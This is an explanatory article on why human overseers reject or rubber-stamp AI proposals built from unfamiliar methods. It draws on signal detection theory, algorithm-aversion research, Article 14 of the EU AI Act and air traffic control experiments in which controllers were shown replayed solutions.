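# Why human overseers resist or rubber-stamp AI plans built from unfamiliar methods

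## The approval decision and its two errors

Human oversight of an AI system often comes down to an approval decision. The system proposes something, such as a drug dose, an aircraft route or a software change, and a person, the overseer, approves, changes or rejects it. The decision is easiest when the overseer would have approached the problem in much the same way. It is harder when the system has used an unfamiliar method, meaning one that the overseer does not use, has not seen or cannot follow. Some overseers then reject sound plans because they look strange. Others rubber-stamp plans, approving them without any examination that could have led them to reject.

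*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this difficulty before modern AI, in industrial process plants and aircraft flight decks where computers had taken over control and people monitored them. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this monitoring an "impossible task". A computer working from fully specified rules decides faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies its criteria more exactly, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge, more loosely, whether its decisions seem acceptable. But the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, so the operator has no clear standard for accepting or refusing a decision when the two disagree.

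Both errors already appear in that paper. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Other companies tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The argument is strongest where the overseer's only standard is the answer he or she would have given, but overseers often have other ways to judge a plan. A timetable that took a computer hours to find may take a person minutes to check for clashes, and an overseer may know something about the case that never reached the system. Bainbridge suggested that if a person must monitor a machine's decisions in detail, the machine should use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a speed he or she can keep up with, even when a different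 method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the decision to find where the disagreement starts. Later research on air traffic control uses the term strategic conformance for the match between a system's way of solving a problem and the overseer's own. Limiting a system to familiar methods, as Bainbridge suggested, gives up whatever the unfamiliar ones would have added.

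### Three things that "strange" can mean

An overseer who calls a plan strange may mean that the proposal itself looks odd, such as turning an aircraft left where any controller would have turned it right. The overseer may instead mean that the method is strange, as when a doctor cannot follow the calculation behind an ordinary drug dose. Or the overseer may object to the plan because it came from a machine, regardless of what it proposes or how the machine produced it.

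Either of these can easily occur without the other. A colleague can propose something outlandish and explain every step, and a simple computer program can run a checklist that the whole department already knows. At work they tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one an overseer is reacting to.

Most experiments vary only one factor, such as the source of the advice or how much of its method people can see. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements made with and without AI advice. In one of the underlying studies, on skin cancer, Vodrahalli and colleagues varied the source by giving dermatologists advice attributed either to an AI or to a group of peers. In another, Chanda and colleagues varied how much of the method was visible. Dermatologists diagnosed the same lesions with the AI's verdict alone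 and later with its reasons as well, which also gave them one more look at each lesion. Such studies mostly capture the oddness of a proposal as disagreement between the AI's answer and the one the person gave or would have given. Researchers usually observe this disagreement rather than arrange it, and the cases on which people and machines disagree may well be harder than the rest. Findings about the label "AI" therefore don't carry over to a plan that looks wrong, and findings about explanations are little help in predicting how people treat an odd proposal from a trusted colleague.

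### Four outcomes and two measures

An overseer's decision about an unfamiliar plan can end in four ways. Approving a sound plan and rejecting a faulty one are both correct. Rejecting a sound plan is a false rejection, and approving a faulty one is a false approval. These categories presume a standard for what counts as faulty, which is not always obvious. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed treating oversight as error detection, and they note that identifying unfair outputs, unlike inaccurate ones, first requires choosing a definition of fairness.

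The proposal borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Two shares describe an overseer's record completely: H, the share of faulty plans the overseer rejects, and F, the share of sound plans the overseer rejects. A good overseer has a high H and a low F.

Neither share means much without the other, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect H. The theory therefore assumes that each plan gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty plans look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer draws a line somewhere and rejects whatever falls above it. Two measures follow:

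d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal distribution, the bell curve. It gives the point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, below which that share of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(.50) is 0; z(.84) is about 1 and z(.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average faulty plan and the average sound plan on the overseer's scale of suspicion. At 0 the overseer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, locates the line relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A negative c means that the overseer rejects readily, and a positive c means that the overseer approves readily. (Some researchers count acceptances where this definition counts rejections, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ alone.)

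A hypothetical example shows how the measures work. An AI system submits 100 plans, 20 faulty and 80 sound, and the overseer reviews them under three conditions.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | Sound plans approved (of 80) | Faulty plans approved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plans | .80 | .10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 72 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar plans, resisted | .90 | .70 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 24 | 2 |
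| Unfamiliar plans, rubber-stamped | .20 | .05 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 76 | 16 |

The resisting overseer approves only 2 faulty plans, the fewest of the three, but rejects 56 sound ones. The rubber-stamping overseer keeps nearly all the sound plans but approves 16 of the 20 faulty ones. Their sensitivity is almost the same, and well under half of what it was for familiar plans. Most of the difference between them comes from where they set the threshold for approval. With the threshold at the midpoint, an overseer with this sensitivity would reject about 65 percent of faulty plans and 35 percent of sound ones, and so would still approve 7 faulty plans and discard 28 sound ones.

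Percent correct does not show this, because the rubber-stamping overseer makes the right decision on 80 of the 100 plans, the same score as approving all 100 unread. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that percent correct, like the hit rate on its own, mixes sensitivity with bias. They give the example of quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a drift in their criterion, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see the faults. Similarly, telling the resisting overseer to be more open-minded, or the rubber-stamping one to be stricter, changes c but not d′.

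An overseer who studies every plan but cannot follow the method will have a low d′, and so will one who could follow it but does not look, so d′ alone cannot distinguish between them. The measures also assume that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and faulty plans, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful. If the spreads differ, d′ changes when the line moves, and a comparison like .76 against .80 loses some of its meaning. Small samples are also a problem. An overseer who catches none of 20 faulty plans has an H of 0, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a common correction, which adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of faulty plans, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21.

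People in real studies can behave like the resisting overseer. In the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer in 34 percent of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80 percent of those where it was wrong. That makes H .80 and F .66, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly −0.6. The AI was right in about 62 percent of the disagreements, so people would have done that well by always accepting its answer. The reported rates imply that they were right in only about 52 percent. They were turning down good advice and gaining rather little protection from bad advice. However, these are averages over very different tasks, from colonoscopy to hotel reviews, and most of the tasks are quick classifications, which differ greatly from judging a plan with many steps.

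### When a plan is worth approving

Where ought the line to be? It depends on the stakes. Let B be the benefit of carrying out a sound plan, L the loss from carrying out a faulty one, and p the chance, in the overseer's judgement, that this particular plan is sound. If rejection counts as zero, approving brings pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

p > L / (L + B)

If the loss is twice the benefit, the threshold is two thirds, and if it is nine times the benefit, the overseer needs to be 90 percent sure that the plan is sound. Rejection sometimes has drawbacks, such as delay or a second attempt at the work. These belong in B, which then stands for the whole difference between approving a sound plan and rejecting it.

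Inspection is useful because it changes p. A suspicious detail lowers p and a successful check raises it, so some plans clear the threshold and others do not. If the overseer learns nothing from inspection, p in the example stays at .80 for every plan, because 80 of the 100 are sound and the overseer cannot tell which. Every plan then falls on the same side of the threshold, so the best policy is to approve them all if L is less than four times B and reject them all if L is more.

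Setting B at 1 gives the total payoff of each policy over the 100 plans:

| Policy | L = 2 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 40 | −100 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar plans | 64 | 36 |
| Unfamiliar plans, resisted | 20 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar plans, rubber-stamped | 44 | −68 |

The right comparison for an overseer is the better of the two blind policies, approving every plan or rejecting every plan. With familiar plans, the overseer beats that policy by 24 points when L is 2 and by 36 when L is 9. The rubber-stamping overseer beats it by 4 points when L is 2 but does far worse than rejecting every plan when L is 9. The resisting overseer beats it by 6 points when L is 9, but when L is 2 earns half of what the organisation would have got by approving every plan without review.

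The same arithmetic explains how one loss of sensitivity can lead to either error. The formula for the best criterion in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reduces here to the odds that a plan is sound, multiplied by B/L. An overseer should reject a plan when the evidence favours "faulty" over "sound" by more than that factor. On the scale of c, the best position for the line is that factor's natural logarithm divided by d′, so the weaker the overseer's sensitivity, the further the line has to move from the middle for the same stakes.

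When the stakes are high, with L at 9, an overseer with a d′ of 2.12 who draws the line in the best place rejects about 92 percent of the faulty plans and 25 percent of the sound ones. If d′ falls to 0.78, the best line still catches about 92 percent of the faulty plans but rejects 74 percent of the sound ones, which is close to the resisting overseer in the example. With L at 2, the best line moves the other way as d′ falls. The share of faulty plans caught drops from 77 percent to 31 percent, while the share of sound plans rejected hardly changes, and the overseer begins to look like a rubber stamp. Both overseers can no longer learn much from looking at the plan, and they are responding sensibly to that rather than becoming more timid or careless.

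This shows only what could happen, and there is some evidence that people do not set their criterion so neatly. People who were poor at a task had more reason to follow the AI, yet Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in criterion between high and low performers. Their most striking case is a task in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Unaided, people were right 51 percent of the time, and the AI was right 87 percent of the time. These people came close to the overseer who learns nothing from inspection, and if both errors were equally bad, they would have done well to accept nearly all of the AI's answers. They relied on it too little, so something besides the stakes was holding them back.

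### What an approval rate leaves out

Organisations that want to know whether their oversight works often have one figure available, the share of proposals that overseers approve. In the example, the approval rates are 76 percent for familiar plans, 26 percent under resistance and 92 percent under rubber-stamping. These rates alone are not enough to show that overseers are vigilant when they approve 26 percent of plans or neglectful when they approve 92 percent.

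But an overseer who rejected 24 of the 100 plans by drawing lots would also have an approval rate of 76 percent, and would let through about 15 faulty plans instead of 4. The rate also changes if the developer improves the AI. If only 2 plans in 100 are faulty, an overseer with the same H and F will approve 89 percent. The approval rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns: H, F and the share of plans that are faulty. Approval rates for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, raise the same problem.

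Very high or very low approval rates are somewhat more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, whatever the official process. That seems right when errors are frequent or the run of decisions is long, but if one plan in a thousand is faulty, an overseer could correctly approve several hundred in a row. A high rejection rate does not prove good oversight either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about frequent correction, and recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases. Measures of agreement with the AI are similarly limited because, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes, they cannot show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence its users require before they decide.

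Separating H from F requires knowing which plans were faulty. The outcome of an approved plan may eventually show this, but a rejected plan usually has no outcome because nobody carried it out. False rejections therefore tend to go unnoticed unless someone later examines the rejected plans or mixes in test cases whose quality is already known.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

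- to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation or stop it.

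For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires companies and public bodies that deploy a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for one group of systems and to August 2028 for another, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

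In signal detection terms, understanding the system and interpreting its output affect sensitivity. The power to override lets an overseer act on a suspicion, so it helps only if the overseer has grounds for one. The clause on automation bias covers only one of the two errors. No matching clause covers the overseer who rejects sound plans because they look strange, and a reminder to beware of over-reliance could make that overseer worse by moving the criterion (c) further towards rejection without improving sensitivity (d′).

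The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, interprets effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that test, the resisting overseer fails when the stakes in the example are low, and the rubber-stamping overseer fails when they are high, even though both have read the manual and have a working stop button. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Article 14 is open to that objection because it sets no minimum share of faulty outputs that an overseer must catch and no maximum share of sound ones they may reject.

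## Why people distrust advice whose workings are hidden

Much of the psychological research on machine advice began with people trusting machines too little, the opposite of the problem that Article 14 guards against. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas had predicted better than people. A later analysis of 136 studies put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. Yet experts and laypeople often still preferred human forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, named this reluctance. Here, algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is at least as accurate as a person's. "Algorithm" in this research can mean anything from a short formula to a modern AI system.

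### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

In their first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer. Participants saw eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well that student had done relative to classmates. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same facts. The researchers told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model from the records of hundreds of students.

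The experimenters then split people into four groups. One watched the model forecast 15 students and learned the true result each time. Another made its own 15 forecasts and learned the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts for ten new students or on their own. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned them a dollar.

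The model was the better choice in every group. In the practice round, its forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among the others. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

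The effect also appeared in two further experiments that used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing air passengers. The participants, 410 in one experiment and 1,036 in the other, made nearly twice as much error as the model. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, which suggests that pride in one's own judgement is not the whole cause. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. These people still chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the 410-person experiment.

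In every condition, participants thought the model more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast, so the chance of being exactly right does not explain why people forgive a human forecaster. Among the people in the larger airline experiment who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 63 percent chose the model if they had not seen it perform. The share was 55 percent among those who had, which is a real drop but still a majority.

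Inflated expectations seem to explain part of this distrust. People with no experience of the airline task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed 6. They also expected to place 17 themselves and placed 2, but this did little to lower their opinion of themselves. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, an error by the model would be a better guide to its future forecasts than a person's error would be to theirs. In the admissions task, though, nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts, so people had little opportunity to learn.

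### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, obtained what looks like the opposite result. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The measure was how far people moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 156.5, they have given the advice a weight of .50. Everyone who answered a given question received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true in the first three experiments, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' estimates.

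| Task | Participants | Weight when the source was "an algorithm" | Weight when the source was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | .45 | .30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | .37 | .21 |
| One stranger's attraction to another | 286 | .38 | .26 |
| The photograph again, with advice from one person | 102 | .50 | .35 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight. People gave it about 11 points less.

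People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 earlier estimates, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have adopted the algorithm's figure outright and moved halfway towards the person's. They moved 34 percent of the way towards the algorithm's figure and 24 percent towards the person's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but fell further short of the weight it deserved. The people in Berger and colleagues' data who relied too little on AI to spot fake hotel reviews may therefore have had no particular objection to machines.

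### What reconciles these findings

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measured trust at different moments. Logg and colleagues measured it before participants had seen the algorithm perform. At that point, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also favoured the model or had no clear preference. Logg and colleagues checked this by rerunning the airline task without feedback, and 88 percent of participants chose the model over another participant's forecast, while 66 percent chose it over their own. People are fairly willing to trust an algorithm at first, though less so when the alternative is their own judgement, and they become less willing after seeing it make mistakes.

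People's distrust of algorithms also depends on the type of task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) combined four laboratory studies with two field studies, which together reached more than 56,000 people. One field study advertised financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. According to the researchers' own summary, *Let the Machine Decide*, 1.8 percent of viewers clicked on the financial advertisement when it offered a human adviser and 1.6 percent when it offered an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5 percent. Castelo and colleagues attribute the gap to how objective each task seems, arguing that people credit machines with logic but not with intuition or feeling, and therefore trust machines with tasks that appear to consist of measurable facts.

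A laboratory experiment supports this explanation, finding that people's reliance on an algorithm depended on what they believed it could do. Participants all did the same task, forecasting the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was .41 with the first description and .22 with the second. Among people who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions, the figures were much closer, at .40 and .36.

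Some results do not fit these explanations. Guessing whether one stranger will find another attractive seems highly subjective, yet participants in Logg and colleagues' experiment preferred the algorithm for it. Perhaps this is because the human alternative was a group of ordinary participants, whereas in the dating advertisement it was an adviser. It may also matter that participants were not choosing a partner for themselves. The timing explanation also has an exception, a 1999 experiment cited by Logg and colleagues in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it err.

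Professionals fit the pattern least well. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from people or algorithms, so this isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Most overseers are professionals in the field they oversee, so a general reluctance to take advice could matter more for them than any feeling about machines.

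### Hidden workings and the illusion of understanding

None of these experiments shows that people distrust an algorithm because they cannot see how it works. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) addressed that possibility in *Making sense of recommendations*, where they compared a computer recommender with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The computer did better than strangers, friends and family members, but people were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought it was easier to understand how a human makes a recommendation.

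Hidden workings explain only part of this resistance. Humour is a matter of taste, and the findings of Castelo and colleagues suggest that people would resist a joke-picking machine even if they knew exactly how it worked. It is also strange to call a friend's method easier to understand, since few people could explain how they know that a joke will amuse their sister.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) took up this second point in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. They argue that a doctor's reasoning is also hidden from patients, and that people only believe they understand it. Psychologists can test for this by asking people to rate their understanding, explain the process step by step, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop suggests that the first rating was an illusion. In the paper's experiments on skin cancer detection, this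 test showed that people's belief that they understood a human decision was illusory.

Further experiments tested whether the illusion explains the reluctance to use medical AI. People felt they understood a doctor's decision better than an algorithm's, and this feeling was associated with a preference for the doctor. After reading a brief explanation of how the algorithm reaches a decision, people felt they understood it better and were more willing to use it. A field test with online advertisements for a skin cancer app gave similar results.

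The explanation experiments are the stronger evidence because they changed people's sense of understanding instead of only measuring it. But a short explanation may also reassure people that the system is competent, and that alone could make them more willing to use it. The participants were also considering which provider to use, while an overseer has to decide whether a particular diagnosis is right. Feeling that they understand the system doesn't necessarily help overseers do that.

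Hidden workings can't be a sufficient cause of distrust. Participants in Logg and colleagues' study often knew nothing about the algorithm except that it was one, and they preferred it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, participants received the same brief description of the model whether or not they had watched it err. Hidden workings may instead make an error harder to interpret. Someone who can see how a forecast went wrong can judge whether the same thing will happen again, while someone who sees only the wrong answer has to guess, and the people in these experiments guessed more generously about other people than about machines. This explanation is a conjecture, since neither experiment varied how much of the method people could see.

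Distrust may also have other causes. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, a 2024 law review article from Harvard, begins its discussion of internal factors with agency and control. In line with that, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

### Slower decisions about X-rays

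Most of this research records what people decide, but van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, also examined how long they take. In two experiments, participants judged whether X-rays showed broken bones. Each image came with advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a person. The supposed human advisers were lay participants in the first experiment and expert radiologists in the second. People took longer to respond when they believed the advice came from an algorithm.

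A slow response can have several causes, and the researchers used an evidence accumulation model to separate them. Such models treat a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which moves towards one answer or the other. The person responds when the total reaches a threshold. Someone may be slow because the evidence accumulates more slowly, as it would if they found the advice less informative. They may have a higher threshold and need more evidence before giving either answer. Or they may start closer to one answer, which makes the other slower to reach.

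These causes leave different traces in the data. In the simplest version of the model, the total starts midway between two thresholds, each at a distance a, and moves towards the correct one at an average rate v. With the noise set to 1, the share of correct decisions P and the average decision time T are

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

T = (a/v) × tanh(va)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. If v and a are both 1, the person is right 88 percent of the time. Raising the threshold by 20 percent makes decisions about 31 percent slower and raises accuracy to 92 percent. Lowering the rate by 20 percent makes them about 9 percent slower and reduces accuracy to 83 percent. Response times and answers together can therefore show which of the two has changed.

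In both experiments, van Maanen and colleagues found higher thresholds for advice from the supposed algorithm. Neither the rate of accumulation nor the starting point differed between the two sources. They conclude that algorithm aversion reflects extra caution rather than a belief that the advice is less reliable.

This threshold differs from the criterion (c), which describes a leaning towards approving or rejecting. Such a leaning would mainly shift the starting point, which did not move. The participants seem to have wanted more evidence before answering either way. That could be an advantage in an overseer, since under the model decisions would be slower but better if the extra time went into examining the X-ray. It is debatable whether this counts as aversion, because a person can hesitate over advice and then give it full weight. People's stated attitudes may also differ from their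 behavior, as with radiologists who rate AI advice poorly yet follow it.

### How large and how general the aversion is

Several recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were on average 0.21 standard deviations less favorable than responses to humans. (This measure, Cohen's d, is not the sensitivity measure d′.) If a response to an AI and a response to a human were picked at random, the response to the AI would be more favorable about 44 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no aversion.

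The average conceals a great deal of variation. According to the full results that Zehnle and colleagues posted, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the reported spread implies that about a third of such studies would find a preference for the AI. Some of the variation is systematic:

| Studies in which | Average effect (d) |
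|---|---|
| the human alternative was an expert | −0.27 |
| the human alternative was not an expert | 0.01 |
| the AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| the two performed equally well | −0.23 |
| the AI performed better | −0.11 |
| the AI had extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| the AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 |

The aversion nearly disappears when the human is not an expert, which helps explain why Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly ordinary participants, found none. This does not explain the X-ray experiments, where people were more cautious about the algorithm even when the human adviser was a layperson. When the AI performs better than the human, the estimated aversion is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but that estimate rests on only 35 results. The reluctance that remains when the AI and the human perform equally well is the clearest sign of aversion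 in the strict sense.

Aversion has also declined. The average was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the recent studies, people's beliefs about AI were no more negative than their beliefs about humans, but their feelings and behaviour were still more negative. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results and similarly describes a "small, decreasing reluctance". However, Zehnle and colleagues included no articles from after 2023, so these averages are weak evidence about current AI systems.

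In another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Across 442 results, the average effect was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. This pattern fits both the dating advertisements and the weight estimates. But the paper's supplement lists all the main experiments described above except the X-ray study among its data, so the framework partly explains the findings that inspired it. When Qin and colleagues replaced one or both of their dimensions with how analytical or emotional a task is, the new combinations did not significantly predict a preference for AI.

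The decline may not extend to professionals. In *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems*, Spatscheck, Airich and Wirsing (2026) showed clinicians identical diagnostic advice attributed to a human expert, a rule-based AI or a generative AI. In preliminary results, clinicians rated the advice as more trustworthy and competent when they thought a human had given it. They treated the two kinds of AI alike, although a rule-based system is usually much easier to trace.

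### The label and the method

This body of research has barely tested how people react when the advice itself seems strange or its method is visible. Spatscheck and colleagues changed what clinicians read about the adviser but kept the advice the same. The same is true of the main experiments by Logg and colleagues, and of the X-ray study. A weight estimate of 163 pounds looks the same whether a person or an algorithm produced it, so nothing in the advice could seem strange to participants. Only 13 of the 440 results that Zehnle and colleagues collected came from studies in which the AI gave any explanation. Those 13 showed about as much aversion as the rest, but they are too few to settle whether seeing the method matters.

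Unlike an overseer, who can examine a plan before deciding on it, participants in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues chose between the model and themselves before seeing the forecasts they were betting on. And because the advice was usually good, giving it more weight usually counted as success, so it is hard to tell people who recognise good advice from people who accept any advice. In the experiment with national security professionals, for example, the advice gave a 12 percent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and this happened on 29 December. People who ignored the advice may well have done better on that question.

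To isolate the effect of an unfamiliar method, an experimenter would have to keep the advice's stated source and quality constant and change only how the problem is solved. For example, the experimenter could show each expert their own solution and a colleague's equally good one, and attribute both to a machine.

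## Air traffic controllers shown solutions unlike their own

MUFASA, a European research project, came close to running this experiment with air traffic controllers. Its researchers recorded how each controller resolved a set of simulated conflicts between aircraft. About three weeks later, they showed each controller some of their own solutions and some of a colleague's, and presented them all as an automated system's advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports the experiment and the smaller studies that followed it.

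Westin judges strategic conformance, the match between a system's approach and the user's, by the system's behaviour and "apparent underlying operations". The operations are only "apparent" because controllers see the manoeuvre a system proposes but have to guess at the calculation behind it. The experiment therefore varied what the supposed system proposed.

The project was a response to controllers' unwillingness to accept several earlier systems for resolving conflicts. Some early projects calculated a mathematically optimal solution, such as the shortest route, whereas controllers tend to use rules of thumb, such as turning one aircraft behind the other. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later designed a tool called CORA to offer a ranked list of solutions based on what groups of controllers had done. Such a list might contain nothing that a particular controller would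 do, a problem avoided by replaying that controller's own solution.

### Resolving a conflict

En-route controllers, who handle aircraft cruising between airports, must keep any two aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict arises when two aircraft are on course to break that limit. The controller has to notice the conflict in time and change the heading, speed or altitude of one or both aircraft.

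Most conflicts have several workable solutions. If two aircraft are due to meet at right angles, the controller can turn either one to pass in front of or behind the other, or change the speed of one. Controllers have no agreed standard for which solution is best. A wide turn leaves more room for error but lengthens the flight, and some controllers in Westin's studies preferred to turn both aircraft a little because they thought it fairer.

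In the MUFASA simulator, all aircraft flew at the same altitude, so controllers could change only headings and speeds. When a controller clicked on an aircraft, a ring appeared around it, with coloured segments marking the headings that would lead to a conflict. Controllers could use the ring to check whether a proposed heading was safe, though it did not recommend one. They were therefore better placed than many overseers, who can neither follow a system's method nor independently check its result.

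### Replays presented as automation

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland first worked by hand through sixteen two-minute traffic scenarios. The researchers had created these by rotating and relabelling four original scenarios to make four versions of each. Every scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, along with other traffic to distract the controller from it.

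The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. The controllers returned and used these advisories, believing they came from an automated aid. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own solution to the same scenario. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which also resolved the conflict but moved a different aircraft or used a different type or direction of manoeuvre.

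Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. If they accepted it, the simulator carried out the manoeuvre at once. If they rejected it, they could resolve the conflict another way. The researchers told them that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Afterwards, the controllers reported not recognising any of the advisories as their own.

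They accepted 337 of 512 advisories, or 65.8 percent. (Westin describes sixteen assisted scenarios for each controller, which would give 256 advisories. The total would double if controllers ran every scenario under both of the authority settings described below.)

| | Accepted | Agreement rating (standard deviations from the mean) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solution | 75.0% | +0.23 | 4.9 s |
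| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | −0.23 | 5.9 s |
| Complex traffic | 74.6% | +0.16 | 5.1 s |
| Simple traffic | 57.0% | −0.16 | 5.7 s |

Controllers rejected 25 percent of their own solutions and 43 percent of their colleagues'. If they would have rejected a quarter of sound advisories regardless of whose solution they were shown, unfamiliarity accounts for the other 18 percentage points. Controllers took longer to reject a colleague's solution than their own, 7.2 seconds on average compared with 6.0, so they did not dismiss unfamiliar solutions on sight. Westin had expected them to be quickest to reject the solutions furthest from their own preferences.

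Some of those 18 points may reflect differences in the quality of the solutions. The researchers chose colleagues' solutions that were safe and workable, but not necessarily as good as the controller's own. The planned conflicts also favoured certain solutions. In one of the four scenarios, 94 percent of controllers' manual solutions sent the same aircraft ahead of the other. Few controllers might choose a contrasting solution to that conflict, perhaps for good reason.

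The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may have accepted advisories without fully evaluating them. Several said afterwards that they became reactive when busy and cut short their assessment of a conflict. Or they may have evaluated the advisories adequately in both conditions, and used the spare time in simple traffic to try out other solutions. The acceptance rates fit both explanations, and because every advisory was safe, a controller who stopped checking would have made no visible mistakes.

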